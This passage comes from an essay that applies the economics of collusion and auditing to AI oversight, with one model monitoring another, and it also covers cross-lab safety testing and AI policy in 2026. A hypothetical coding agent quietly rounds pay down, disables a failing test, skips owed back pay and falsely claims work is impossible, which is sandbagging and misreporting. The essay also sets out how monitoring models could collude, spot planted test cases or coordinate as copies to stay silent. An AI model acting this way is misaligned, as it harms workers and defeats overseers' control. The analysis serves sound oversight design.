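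This result assumes that the owner has no other evidence of quality. If faulty parts later lead to complaints, the owner can tie the engineer's pay to the complaints. The result also assumes that the worker and the engineer can trust each other to keep a bargain that no court would enforce. Tirole thinks most side payments are favors, not cash, and that long relationships make such bargains easier to keep. The effect of long relationships may be one reason companies hire outside consultants and governments rotate officials.

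### The price of silence

A simple inequality brings these considerations together. Suppose a monitor has already found a fault. It reports the fault if

r + qL > (k + s)G.

On the left, r is the reward for a true report, q is the chance that someone discovers the monitor's silence, and L is what the monitor then loses. On the right, G is what the watched party gains from silence, k is the share of that gain it can pass on to the monitor, and s is the weight the monitor itself puts on the gain. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) uses a similar but narrower condition, in which a monitor takes a bribe only if the bribe is worth more than the chance of getting caught times the wage at risk.

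Suppose G is 10, k is 0.6, q is 0.1 and L is 20. A monitor that stays silent then loses 2 on average. If it doesn't care about the watched party's gain (s = 0), silence is worth 6 before that loss, so the reward r must exceed 4. If it values that gain half as much as the watched party does (s = 0.5), silence is worth 11 before the loss, and r must exceed 9. Without any reward, the chance of discovery q would have to be above 30 percent in the first case and 55 percent in the second.

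A designer can reduce k by blocking side payments, but this doesn't affect s. With k at zero and s at 0.5, r must still exceed 3.

For coalition partners, s is usually negative. In the two-ministry example, A gained 2.1 by breaking the compromise and B lost 4.1, so B's s was about −2. B would have reported the breach without any reward, even if A had offered it the whole gain. A monitoring model with an s of zero has no such motive, so the designer has to make up for it with r, q and L.

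Harsher penalties for the watched party can make this harder. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, note that a manager who faces a heavier punishment will offer the auditor a bigger bribe. If a heavier punishment raises G from 10 to 15 in the example with s at zero, the reward has to exceed 7 instead of 4.

### When rewards produce false accusations

The designer can't just make r very large, because a monitor that has found nothing could collect the reward by inventing a fault. Suppose staff expose a false report with probability f, and the monitor then loses F. Inventing a fault pays if r is greater than fF, so the reward has to satisfy

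(k + s)G − qL < r < fF.

If F is 20 and staff expose a quarter of false reports, the upper limit on the reward is 5. With s at zero, any reward between 4 and 5 will lead the monitor to report real problems and not invent false ones. With s at 0.5, the reward has to exceed 9, so no reward will work until staff expose more than 45 percent of false reports. A monitor that shares the watched party's aims therefore needs much more of the human checking it was meant to reduce.

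A monitor that can profit from a false report can also threaten to make one. Kofman and Lawarrée's later work on two supervisors avoids this problem by assuming that a supervisor can't fake evidence without the agent's help. That assumption is fairly safe when a monitor reports a bug that staff can reproduce by running the payroll software, but much less safe when it reports that the acting model seemed evasive.

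Rewards may also go to monitors that don't need them. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, consider a principal who doesn't know whether an auditor is honest. To deter collusion, the principal must reward both honest and dishonest auditors for refusing bribes, so it may be better to tolerate some collusion. With AI, rewarding a model that was already honest might lead to more false alarms rather than extra spending.

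### Setting watchers against each other

If an incorruptible watcher is available but expensive, the principal can use it occasionally. Kofman and Lawarrée's 1993 model has internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, and external auditors, who are costly but don't collude. It may be best to send in the external auditors at random.

Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, ask what to do if every available supervisor might take a bribe. Their answer is to send two and compare their reports. If the reports differ, the principal rewards the supervisor with the evidence and punishes the other. Suppose the agent gains 10 from silence, so it can offer each supervisor at most 5, and the reward and the punishment are both 6. The supervisors' payoffs are then:

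| | Second supervisor tells the truth | Second supervisor lies |
|---|---|---|
| **First supervisor tells the truth** | 0 and 0 | 6 and −1 |
| **First supervisor lies** | −1 and 6 | 5 and 5 |

Each supervisor does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. The supervisors face the same prisoner's dilemma as coalition parties, except that here the principal benefits from it.

Two supervisors cost twice as much as one, so the principal might send the second only half the time and raise the punishment to compensate. Kofman and Lawarrée find that this may not work, however severe the punishment. Suppose the reward is 9 and the supervisors never learn whether they are first or second. A supervisor that expects the other to take the bribe expects no punishment. By lying, it gives up only a one-in-three chance of being second and collecting the 9, so it will accept any bribe above 3.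 The agent can afford to pay more than 6 to each supervisor it has to bribe.

The principal can fix this by sometimes telling the second supervisor its position, without letting the agent know. A supervisor who knows it is second also knows that the first took a bribe, so it can collect 9 for certain by telling the truth. The agent can't afford to outbid that after paying the first supervisor. The first supervisor now risks being punished for taking a bribe, so the punishment can deter it again. If the principal informs half of the second supervisors, a punishment above 21 prevents collusion in this example.

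All this depends on the supervisors having perfect information and being unable to talk to each other. Kofman and Lawarrée add that collusion becomes more likely if the same people play the game repeatedly.

A designer can also give each watcher only part of the information. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, argue that dividing regulatory tasks among several self-interested regulators can limit the damage each can do. A regulator who sees everything knows how much its silence is worth to the firm and can set its bribe to match. If a regulator sees only half and wants an offer that the firm will accept whatever the other half contains, it has to ask for less, and a smaller bribe costs the principal less to outbid. The argument assumes that regulators make such safe offers. A regulator willing to risk a refusal might ask for more.

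In Ortner and Chassang's scheme, the principal keeps the price of a monitor's silence secret from the watched party. Suppose misconduct brings in 6 and a report would cost the wrongdoer 10. If every monitor is known to accept 5, the wrongdoer pays 5 and keeps 1, so the principal has to raise every monitor's price to 6 to deter misconduct. The principal could instead give 60 percent of monitors a price of 6 and the rest a price near zero, without revealing which are which. A tiny bribe would then fail 60 percent of the time, for an expected loss of 6 that cancels the gain from misconduct. A bribe of 6 would also use up the whole gain. Misconduct is therefore unprofitable at an average price of 3.6 instead of 6.

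Ortner and Chassang estimate that randomizing monitors' pay could cut the cost of incentives by more than half under plausible assumptions. But if monitors already differ in how much they dislike taking bribes, and the watched party doesn't know how each one feels, adding more uncertainty can make bribery easier to arrange.

### Testing the monitor with planted cases

In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) distinguish between paying a supervisor to misreport a finding and paying it not to monitor. A supervisor that doesn't monitor has no finding to conceal, and it may stop monitoring without a bribe, just to save effort.

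*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010; journal version 2012) addresses this problem with a story about a restaurant. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to compare the money in the till with the night's bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but no reason to count either.

Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can't tell which answer will earn his wage unless he counts. Airport security authorities do something similar when they superimpose images of bombs on inspectors' screens.

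Suppose checking costs the monitor 1, and 5 percent of cases contain a planted fault. The principal pays 20 for catching a planted fault and about 1.05 for correctly passing a clean case. A monitor that always says "clean" earns 1 on average, and so does one that always says "fault". A monitor that checks earns 2 on average and spends 1, so it also nets 1. Raising both payments slightly makes checking the best choice. The principal has to pay more for each catch when planted faults are rarer.

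This scheme makes both silence and blanket false accusations unprofitable. But it assumes that the principal knows the right answer even when nothing has been planted. If a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage for reporting honestly. This hardly matters in Rahman's model, where the workers have good reason to behave. But payroll code will contain real faults that nobody planted, and staff would have to investigate reports of those separately before scoring them.

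Rahman also acknowledges that the scheme is vulnerable to collusion, because the monitor needn't check if someone reveals which cases are planted. An acting model that helped to plant the faults could tell the monitoring model which ones they were, or the monitoring model could learn to recognize their style. In either case, the monitoring model could report the planted faults and stay silent about the rest, and its test results would still look excellent.

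### What the terms could mean for a model

Training is the closest thing to r for a model. A developer can score a monitoring model's reports and adjust the model so that accurate reporting becomes more common. Scoring requires cases where someone knows the correct answer. r is then a learned tendency, which may not carry over to situations that differ from the training.

L could be a low score during training or replacement by another model after release. A low score can change a model's behavior whether or not the model has aims. The threat of replacement can deter only a model that can anticipate it and has an aim that replacement would frustrate, and this may be the kind of model people have most reason to monitor.

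The equivalent of a side payment can arise between models without money. If a developer trains both models to finish the payroll project on time, the monitoring model also benefits from silence, even though the acting model gives it nothing. The developer can remove this part of k by scoring the monitoring model only on whether its reports are correct.

Favors are harder to remove if models take turns acting and checking. Suppose a monitor that stays silent gives up a reward of 5 and faces an expected penalty of 2, for a total loss of 7. In return, the other model covers for it next time, which is worth 10. If both models keep to this, the exchange is worthwhile as long as the chance of another turn is above 70 percent. It requires each model to remember the favor or find a record of it, and to recognize its partner. Wiping their memories between tasks and hiding their identities should make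 such exchanges harder.

Two copies of one model might stay silent without any exchange if each reasons superrationally, treating its decision as a rule for both. If a copy is equally likely to act or to monitor, then under a rule of silence it gains G half the time and loses r + qL the other half. Silence is therefore the better rule if G is greater than r + qL, the same condition as when k + s = 1. With G at 10 and qL at 2, the reward r would have to exceed 8 to make silence the worse rule.

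Kofman and Lawarrée's scheme with two supervisors fails for the same reason. Copies that expect to match each other compare only the outcomes where both lie or both are honest, and lying gives them 5 each while honesty gives them nothing.

Copies may also coordinate without any such reasoning. Two people who must meet in a strange city but can't talk to each other might both go to the main station at noon because it seems obvious. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point. Models with the same training are likely to settle on the same choices in this way, and if one of those is to let minor faults pass, all the copies may do it. But copies don't always act alike. When some of Google DeepMind's agents cheated, others raised the alarm.

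### Is collusion among different systems fragile?

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that designers can prevent advanced AI systems from colluding by making them sufficiently different and keeping them apart. He made the case in a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended it in an online debate in 2022, and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). On this view, people can use systems they don't trust if other systems compete to find faults in the work of those systems.

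According to Drexler, collusion is easier when there are few participants, when they have similar histories and goals, when they communicate freely, when they make repeated decisions that everyone can observe, and when the collusion can survive a defection. Designers can reverse these conditions, often for ordinary practical reasons. A company that wants good plans might ask several different models to propose them and several others to criticize them, giving each only the information it needs. One honest critic could then expose a deception that all the others had joined.

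The reporting inequality supports part of this argument. If the watched party needs every monitor to stay silent, it must divide its side payments among them. Assume that G, q and L are unchanged, and that the watched party can still pass on 60 percent of its gain in total.

| Monitors | Reward each needs if s = 0 | Reward each needs if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 4 | More than 9 |
| 2 | More than 1 | More than 6 |
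| 4 | None | More than 4.5 |
| 10 | None | More than 3.6 |

Adding monitors reduces the side payment each one can receive, but it doesn't reduce the effect of shared aims. A monitor with s at 0.5 needs a reward of at least 3, however many monitors there are. Drexler's design therefore depends heavily on the models having different aims, and using models from different developers doesn't ensure this.

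Critics in the 2022 debate replied that very capable systems would cooperate whenever they could all gain by it, and would find ways to do so that their designers hadn't foreseen. Even two systems with different goals could agree to get people out of the way and divide what was left. The critics added that such systems might predict one another's choices well enough to cooperate without communicating, while people could not predict the systems' choices.

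Drexler responded that dismissing a promising approach would require something close to a theorem, and that the critics had offered only a general claim about smart entities. He also rejected their picture of the systems, arguing that a program can answer questions brilliantly without having lasting goals of its own, and that a program that handles each question separately has no later opportunity to collect its share.

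Others objected that systems with unrelated goals would have no more reason to side with one another than with people. The critics replied that two systems would have something to gain from a deal unless their goals were exactly opposed. But even if both could gain, each may not be able to trust the other to keep the deal, especially when any participant could profit by exposing the rest.

The disagreement is largely about which kind of system people will build. If models have lasting aims and can predict one another, Drexler's barriers may fail, because the models can coordinate without the channels the designer has closed. Models with neither trait are unlikely to collude in the critics' sense, though they may still share mistakes. One participant in the debate found Drexler persuasive about large, carefully designed groups, but expected two very capable systems with few constraints to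 collude. The company with one acting model and one monitoring model is closer to that pair than to a large group.

### Borrowing from the fight against cartels

Governments have long experience of breaking up collusion between companies. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts their methods into five groups and proposes an AI counterpart for each. The paper contains no new experiments, and much of it concerns competing agents. Some of the proposals work less well when one model is supposed to report another.

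**Sanctions.** Governments fine companies that collude, ban them from public contracts and sometimes imprison their managers. Idowu and colleagues suggest penalizing AI systems with lower scores, loss of tools or exclusion from a platform. They cite simulations by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs lost points for charging more than the market average, and collusion almost disappeared as the penalty grew. But a monitor that stays silent may go unpenalized unless staff planted the fault it failed to report.

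Idowu and colleagues also worry that a developer could escape a sanction by releasing a slightly altered "Model A.1" with a clean record. This is a serious problem for bans and reputation scores, but less so for penalties in training, because a version built from the corrected model would probably keep much of the correction.

**Leniency.** Competition authorities often spare the first cartel member to confess. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Leniency works by making conspirators suspicious of one another. Suppose two colluders each face a 10 percent chance of losing 20 if both stay silent, an expected loss of 2. If one of them thinks the other has an even chance of confessing, its expected loss from silence rises to 11, and it does better to confess first.

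Copies of one model may lack that suspicion of each other. If each expects the other to act as it does, both will stay silent, because each then loses 2. If both rushed to confess, one would go free and the other would lose 20, an average loss of 10. Idowu and colleagues add that a model may have learned to collude without representing it as collusion, and would then have nothing to confess. They also warn that agents might take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards.

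**Monitoring and auditing.** Idowu and colleagues propose detailed logs, random audits and separate overseer agents with no stake in the main task. Having no stake makes an overseer harder to tempt, but it also means the overseer loses nothing when other agents misbehave, so, like Bob on a fixed wage, it needs some other reason to look. Audits also have to distinguish agents that are coordinating from agents whose behavior is merely correlated. If the overseers are AI systems too, the agents they watch may learn to manipulate them.

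**Market design.** Regulators can make collusion harder to sustain by using sealed bids or helping new competitors enter. In France, three mobile operators had avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012. For AI, Idowu and colleagues suggest one-off interactions, limited communication, changing identities and a mix of models. These measures should disrupt favors and agreements, but they do less about a single monitoring model that reports nothing. Idowu and colleagues also note that restricting communication can make it harder for an agent to report collusion.

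**Governance** measures include independent oversight, rotating staff and giving people the power to shut a system down. Independence carries over best to AI systems, because it applies first to people. For example, the team that wants the payroll software finished shouldn't set the threshold at which the monitoring model raises an alarm. Rotation carries over less well. A new human inspector has a different history and probably owes no favors. Replacing a monitoring model with the next version from the same developer may also end an exchange of favors, but if both versions learned the same aim, s stays the same.

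## Which coalition mechanisms would work for AI oversight?

Coalition partners struggle to check a ministry mainly because they lack its staff. This is less of a problem for a monitoring model, which may have as much expertise in payroll software as the acting model. But the monitor may have no incentive to report what it finds, and it may not have a full record of what the acting model did. Mechanisms that depend mostly on expertise should therefore work fairly well between AI models. Those that depend on the watcher's own interests need people to supply that incentive.

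Mareike Kleine's *Trading Control* (2013) extends the coalition argument to international organizations, which governments share much as parties share a cabinet. So the argument doesn't depend on having ministers or a parliament. But member governments, like parties, have their own interests and answer to people at home. AI models may have neither, so extending the argument to them is a larger step.

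### A payroll job that goes wrong in four ways

Suppose the company keeps the acting model on as a coding agent that edits and runs the payroll software. The monitoring model comes from another developer, and staff decide when the two disagree. The staff ask for overtime pay that counts every minute and back pay for everyone the old software underpaid, including former employees.

The agent departs from this in four ways. It rounds each shift down to the nearest quarter hour, so workers lose about seven minutes a shift on average. It switches off an automatic test that its code keeps failing. It never writes the part that pays former employees. And it tells the staff that nobody can recover last spring's time sheets automatically, although it could have recovered them that way with more work.

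A reviewer can find the rounding rule and the disabled test, but the missing back pay and the false excuse are closer to gatekeeping. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately performs below its ability, as the agent does with the time sheets. Sandbagging is hard to detect from finished work because a poor result looks the same whether the model held back or did its best. In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison of ten methods for detecting it.

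The table shows how each coalition mechanism would probably do, assuming that the monitoring model reports what it finds.

| Coalition mechanism | AI counterpart | Faulty work | Missing work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition agreement | A written specification for judging both models | Makes clear what counts as a fault | Good chance, if the specification lists the task |
| Watchdog junior minister | A monitoring model with continuous access | Good chance | Some chance, if the record shows what the agent dropped |
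| Committee review | A check before a change takes effect | Good chance, and in time to prevent harm | Little chance |
| Parliamentary questions | Queries on demand | Some chance | Good chance, if someone thinks to ask |
| Shared responsibility | Two models that must both approve | Good chance | Little chance, unless each model plans the work separately |

### A specification with a line for every duty

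The coalition agreement is the mechanism best suited to AI oversight, where its equivalent is a specification. A useful line in a specification is concrete enough to test, such as "someone who left in March and is owed 40 hours' pay receives it in January". If the back pay is missing, the test fails, even if the monitoring model didn't detect the omission.

A specification can also help the staff notice when the monitoring model leaves something out. If they require the model to mark every line of the specification as met, not met or unclear, it can't skip the line about former employees unnoticed, and the staff can check whether its mark is right.

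This works only if people decide what goes into the specification. If the coding agent drafts it, the agent can leave out former employees, and the work will still look complete in every later check.

Coalition parties also have a reason to argue about what their agreement means. Suppose the specification says to count "every minute worked" and doesn't mention the time workers spend putting on safety gear. Parties representing workers and employers would soon discover they read this differently. Two models may read it the same way and continue without raising the question, so the staff should ask each model for a list of unclear lines before the work starts, and settle those themselves.

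The specification helps least with the lost time sheets. It can require the agent to recover them where possible, but the agent has already reported that it isn't possible.

### A rival's model inside the project

The AI counterpart of a watchdog junior minister is a monitoring model from another developer that follows the agent's work as it happens. It records the files the agent opens, the commands it runs and the drafts it abandons. The record might show, for example, that the agent opened the list of former employees and started writing a payment routine that it later dropped, neither of which would appear in the finished code.

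Some weaknesses of human watchdogs are easy to avoid with AI monitors. Israel's junior ministers were busy with their own policy areas, but the staff can have the monitoring model do nothing but monitor. They can also stop it from advising the agent, so that the agent doesn't learn how much drift the monitor will allow. If the agent needs advice, a separate model can provide it.

A junior minister's party is harder to replace, because it gives the minister a reason to report. The company would have to give an AI monitor such a reason through rewards and planted tests, and keep checking that both work.

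Access to agents' reasoning is also a growing problem. Many models reason in writing before they act, and a monitor can search that reasoning for options the agent considered and rejected. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did. OpenAI says this wasn't intentional, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor. In May 2026 AISI published a report on how today's oversight methods could degrade as models become more capable.

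Losing the agent's written reasoning matters more for detecting missing work than for detecting faulty work. A faulty rounding rule stays in the code whether or not the agent explained it. If the agent decides not to pay former employees and never writes that down, the decision may leave no trace. The monitoring model can then only compare what the agent looked at with what it produced.

The agent's developer may also refuse to show its model's full reasoning to a competitor's model, but it would have less reason to withhold that reasoning from its own monitoring model. The company may therefore have to choose between a competitor's monitor that sees only part of the reasoning and the developer's own monitor, which sees all of it. Leading models from different developers make very similar mistakes, so the developer's monitor might catch more unintentional errors because it sees more. That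 monitor would be a worse choice if the developer's models also shared an unwanted aim.

### A check before anyone gets paid

Committee review also transfers well to AI oversight when the problem is faulty work. The monitoring model could run the new software on a copy of last month's records and compare the resulting payslips with the originals, which would reveal the rounding rule before any money moves.

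The monitoring model needs the power to hold a change until it approves or the staff overrule it. In the extended version of Martin and Vanberg's game, this power raises q, the chance that a challenge succeeds. German committees were strong partly because they could rewrite bills, but the monitoring model doesn't need to rewrite code, and if it did, someone would have to check its version too. The agent shouldn't be able to skip the check by declaring a change urgent. Martin and Vanberg counted a similar power as a weakness in a parliament.

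People still have to settle the disputes, which is much of the work. Suppose the agent makes 400 changes in a month, 20 of them faulty. The monitoring model flags half of the faulty changes and 5 percent of the sound ones, so staff have 29 disputes to settle, 10 over faulty changes and 19 over sound ones. At half an hour each, these take 14.5 hours, compared with 200 hours for reading all 400 changes.

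The other 10 faulty changes get through. If the staff also read a random tenth of the approved changes, which takes another 18.5 hours, they should expect to find about one of those 10. In roughly one month out of three, they would find none. Over several months, a sample of that size can give a rough idea of how many faults the monitor misses, but it won't remove many of them.

The staff can settle disputes faster if the monitoring model has to attach evidence. If it only writes that the overtime code looks wrong, the agent can reply with a long technical defense. But the staff need no technical judgment to assess a payslip that shows eight hours' pay for a shift of eight hours and 14 minutes.

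Review does little about tasks that agents skip, and stricter review might even lead agents to skip more, as it seems to have led ministers to shelve contested reforms. Suppose a developer trains agents to get a high share of their proposed changes accepted. An agent that attempts all ten of its tasks and gets nine accepted scores 90 percent. Another agent skips the two hardest, calling them infeasible, gets the other eight accepted and scores 100 percent. The developer could avoid rewarding the second agent for skipping tasks by dividing accepted work by all ten tasks in the specification, which gives the first agent 90 percent and the second 80 percent.

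### Questions with checkable answers

A minister usually gives parliament one prepared answer, but the staff can ask the agent the same question many times, in separate conversations, and look for differences. This makes queries easy to add to the other checks.

The wording of a question matters because the agent still writes the answer. It can easily reply to "Have you finished the back pay?" with a reassuring yes, whereas "Which part of the program pays people who have left?" requires an answer that the staff or the monitoring model can look up. Someone has to think of the questions, but the specification lists topics, and software can turn each line into a question.

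Questions may also help with the lost time sheets, because the staff can ask another model to recover a single week. If that model succeeds, the agent was either mistaken or holding back, and the staff can give the second model the job without deciding which. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the second model may lack the skill or have learned the same habit of avoiding tedious work.

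Consistent answers aren't proof of honesty, though, because ten copies of the agent may give the same false excuse.

### Two models and two plans

The company could require both models to approve every change. But if the second model only reads the first one's code, this is the same as the check before payday. Coalition parties gain more from shared responsibility because each has its own civil servants working on the issue. To copy that, the company would have each model draw up its own plan from the specification before seeing the other's.

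Suppose an agent and the model monitoring it each write a plan for a task that takes 200 steps, and each accidentally omits 20. If their omissions have a correlation of 0.5, both omit the same 11 steps, so comparing the plans reveals only nine of the agent's 20 omissions. If the agent instead omits 20 steps deliberately, and the monitor misses a tenth of those, as it does with steps in general, the comparison reveals 18. Comparing separate plans therefore works better against deliberate omissions than against correlated mistakes, unless both models have learned to avoid the same work.

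The rule for settling differences between the two plans also matters. If only the steps in both plans go ahead, either model can block the back pay by leaving it out, just as either of two ministries can keep an issue off the agenda. It would be safer to require both models' approval for any change to the live payroll, but to keep every step that appears in either plan until a person agrees to drop it.

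Joint approval also holds up sound work. If two reviewing models each independently reject 5 percent of sound changes by mistake, nearly 10 percent of those changes have to wait for the staff. That delay may be acceptable for a payment but probably isn't for the layout of a menu.

### When people test a rival's models

In all five arrangements, one model watches another while it works. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something different in the summer of 2025, when people at each company ran its internal safety tests on models the other had already released.

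OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. It used Anthropic's public API, the interface customers' software uses to send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have blocked the tests.

| OpenAI's tests | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Keeping to standing instructions when a user's request conflicts with them | Slightly better than o3, OpenAI's best performer |
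| Resisting attempts to talk the model out of its safety training | Worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding invented facts | Declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time; o3 and o4-mini declined less but invented more |
| Scheming in invented situations | Sonnet 4 did about as well as o3, the best of OpenAI's models; Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned first |

Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models also found faults. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models appeared seriously misaligned, and o3 behaved most robustly. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more often, such as by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

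OpenAI warns against reading the results as a ranking. Each company knew its own models better and had different access to them. In one set of tests, OpenAI replayed attacks that its testers had developed against OpenAI's models, so Claude may have had other weaknesses that nobody looked for. An automatic grader also made mistakes. After OpenAI allowed for these mistakes, the Claude models did about as well as o3 in one scenario. The tests used deliberately difficult situations, so they don't measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary work.

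Rival companies resemble coalition partners more closely than rival models do. OpenAI's staff have a commercial reason to look for faults in Claude, but also to exaggerate them, and each company may hold back criticism if both have embarrassing results about the other's models. The published findings don't look like the product of such restraint, since each company criticized the other's models and OpenAI reported tests in which Claude did better than its own. But readers can't tell whether either company left anything out.

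This kind of testing misses different problems than monitoring in use does. It examines a model at one moment, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time it published the results. It also can't reveal that an agent left former employees out of one company's payroll, which a monitoring model might catch.

The two could support each other. Before relying on the monitoring model, the payroll company could let a third developer test it on sample code with planted faults. That developer wants to sell its own monitoring model, so it has a good reason to look for faults this one misses.

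AI already does some of the work when people test models. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes Petri, a free tool in which AI agents create test environments for other models. A company can use such a tool before it gives an agent real work, whereas a monitoring model watches the agent while it does that work.

### What has followed the 2025 exercise

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies came close in 2026 to agreeing on a second round of tests of each other's models. 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), a Chinese financial news service that summarized the report, adds that the agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have had API access to the other's released models, but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

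Leaving out unreleased models would have left a serious gap. Developers use some models internally before releasing them, so a rival that could test only released models would find a fault only after it could already have caused harm. A coalition partner that saw bills only after they became law would have the same problem.

The companies have also been working together more broadly, in ways that needn't involve testing one another's models. In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, revealed that safety partnerships with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been under way for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

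Developers have also promised to give more access to independent evaluators, who don't work for a rival. That September, OpenAI announced that outside groups could test its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Testing during training could cover the unreleased models that the proposed deal with Anthropic left out.

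The evaluators' independence is less certain. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Unlike a watchdog junior minister, who owes the post to a rival party, these evaluators depend on the company they are evaluating for access. Both companies have publicly endorsed evaluators' freedom to publish, but both privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the discussions.

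*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science of testing and the evaluators' independence. Even an evaluator with full access and freedom to publish needs tests that measure the right thing.

### What the Paris Call promises

Voters can punish a coalition party that hid a partner's failure. Governments could play a similar role for AI developers, and the Paris Call of November 9, 2026 is a small step towards that. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, including France, Britain, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

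The developers agreed to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also accepted that this should fit existing practices, which gives them a lot of discretion. All the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. That could make it easier to notice when a company has published nothing on a subject that its rivals have tested.

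The text on shared alerts is more tentative. The signatories recognized the value of telling one another promptly about serious cyber incidents and cases where people lose control of an AI system. This could include direct alerts between AI companies. But they agreed only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

The Paris Call sets no penalty for a company that stays silent about an incident. An alert system could raise the chance that a hidden incident is discovered, but it wouldn't add much to what the company loses if it is. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA criticized the Call for lacking enforcement power.

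Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, including employees. These channels are for people, and the Call doesn't discuss AI models that monitor one another or how to handle their reports. At Google DeepMind, the agents that raised the alarm wrote to a channel that nobody read, so a developer that uses monitoring models would have to decide who reads their reports and how quickly.

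### Secrets, contracts and competition law

Developers have commercial reasons to keep rivals away from their models. The AI companies in Reuters' report fear that evaluators working inside one laboratory could take its secrets to another. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The secrets can also include facts that matter for judging a model's risk, which leads to arguments about what to redact.

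A monitoring model could keep what it sees confidential more reliably than a human evaluator, whose memory can't be erased. Staff can run the model on an isolated machine, release only its report and erase everything else it produced. But if the agent's developer ran the machine, it might get access to the weights of its competitor's monitoring model, so both developers would probably want a neutral host.

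Contracts cause a different problem. Fortune (2026) notes that most AI vendors' terms prohibit distillation, though legal experts consider the practice a gray area. The payroll company can presumably read one model's report on another without violating those terms. It is less clear whether the agent's developer could collect thousands of such reports and train its next model on them. That could be the best use of the reports, since it would correct the agent's habits, but it would also mean training on a competitor's output.

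A similar dispute arose around the 2025 exercise. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic revoked another OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging a breach of its ban on using Claude to improve competing products. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba called the events unrelated, and Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini hoped that OpenAI's safety researchers would keep their access. Even so, a company that relies on a rival's model for monitoring could lose access to it over an unrelated dispute, so it would need a contract that separately protects access for safety work.

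Competition law could discourage developers from cooperating at all. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that all the leading AI companies had signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier" by August 2026. The next month, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the consumers accuse the companies of agreeing to slow AI down and built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver.

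An agreement to delay products directly affects what customers can buy. An agreement to share test results is probably easier to defend, especially if the companies exchange only safety findings and publish them. It would become riskier if they also discussed what to do about the findings, for instance by agreeing that neither would release a model with a certain fault. If a government body received the results and made that decision itself, the companies would not have to agree on it.
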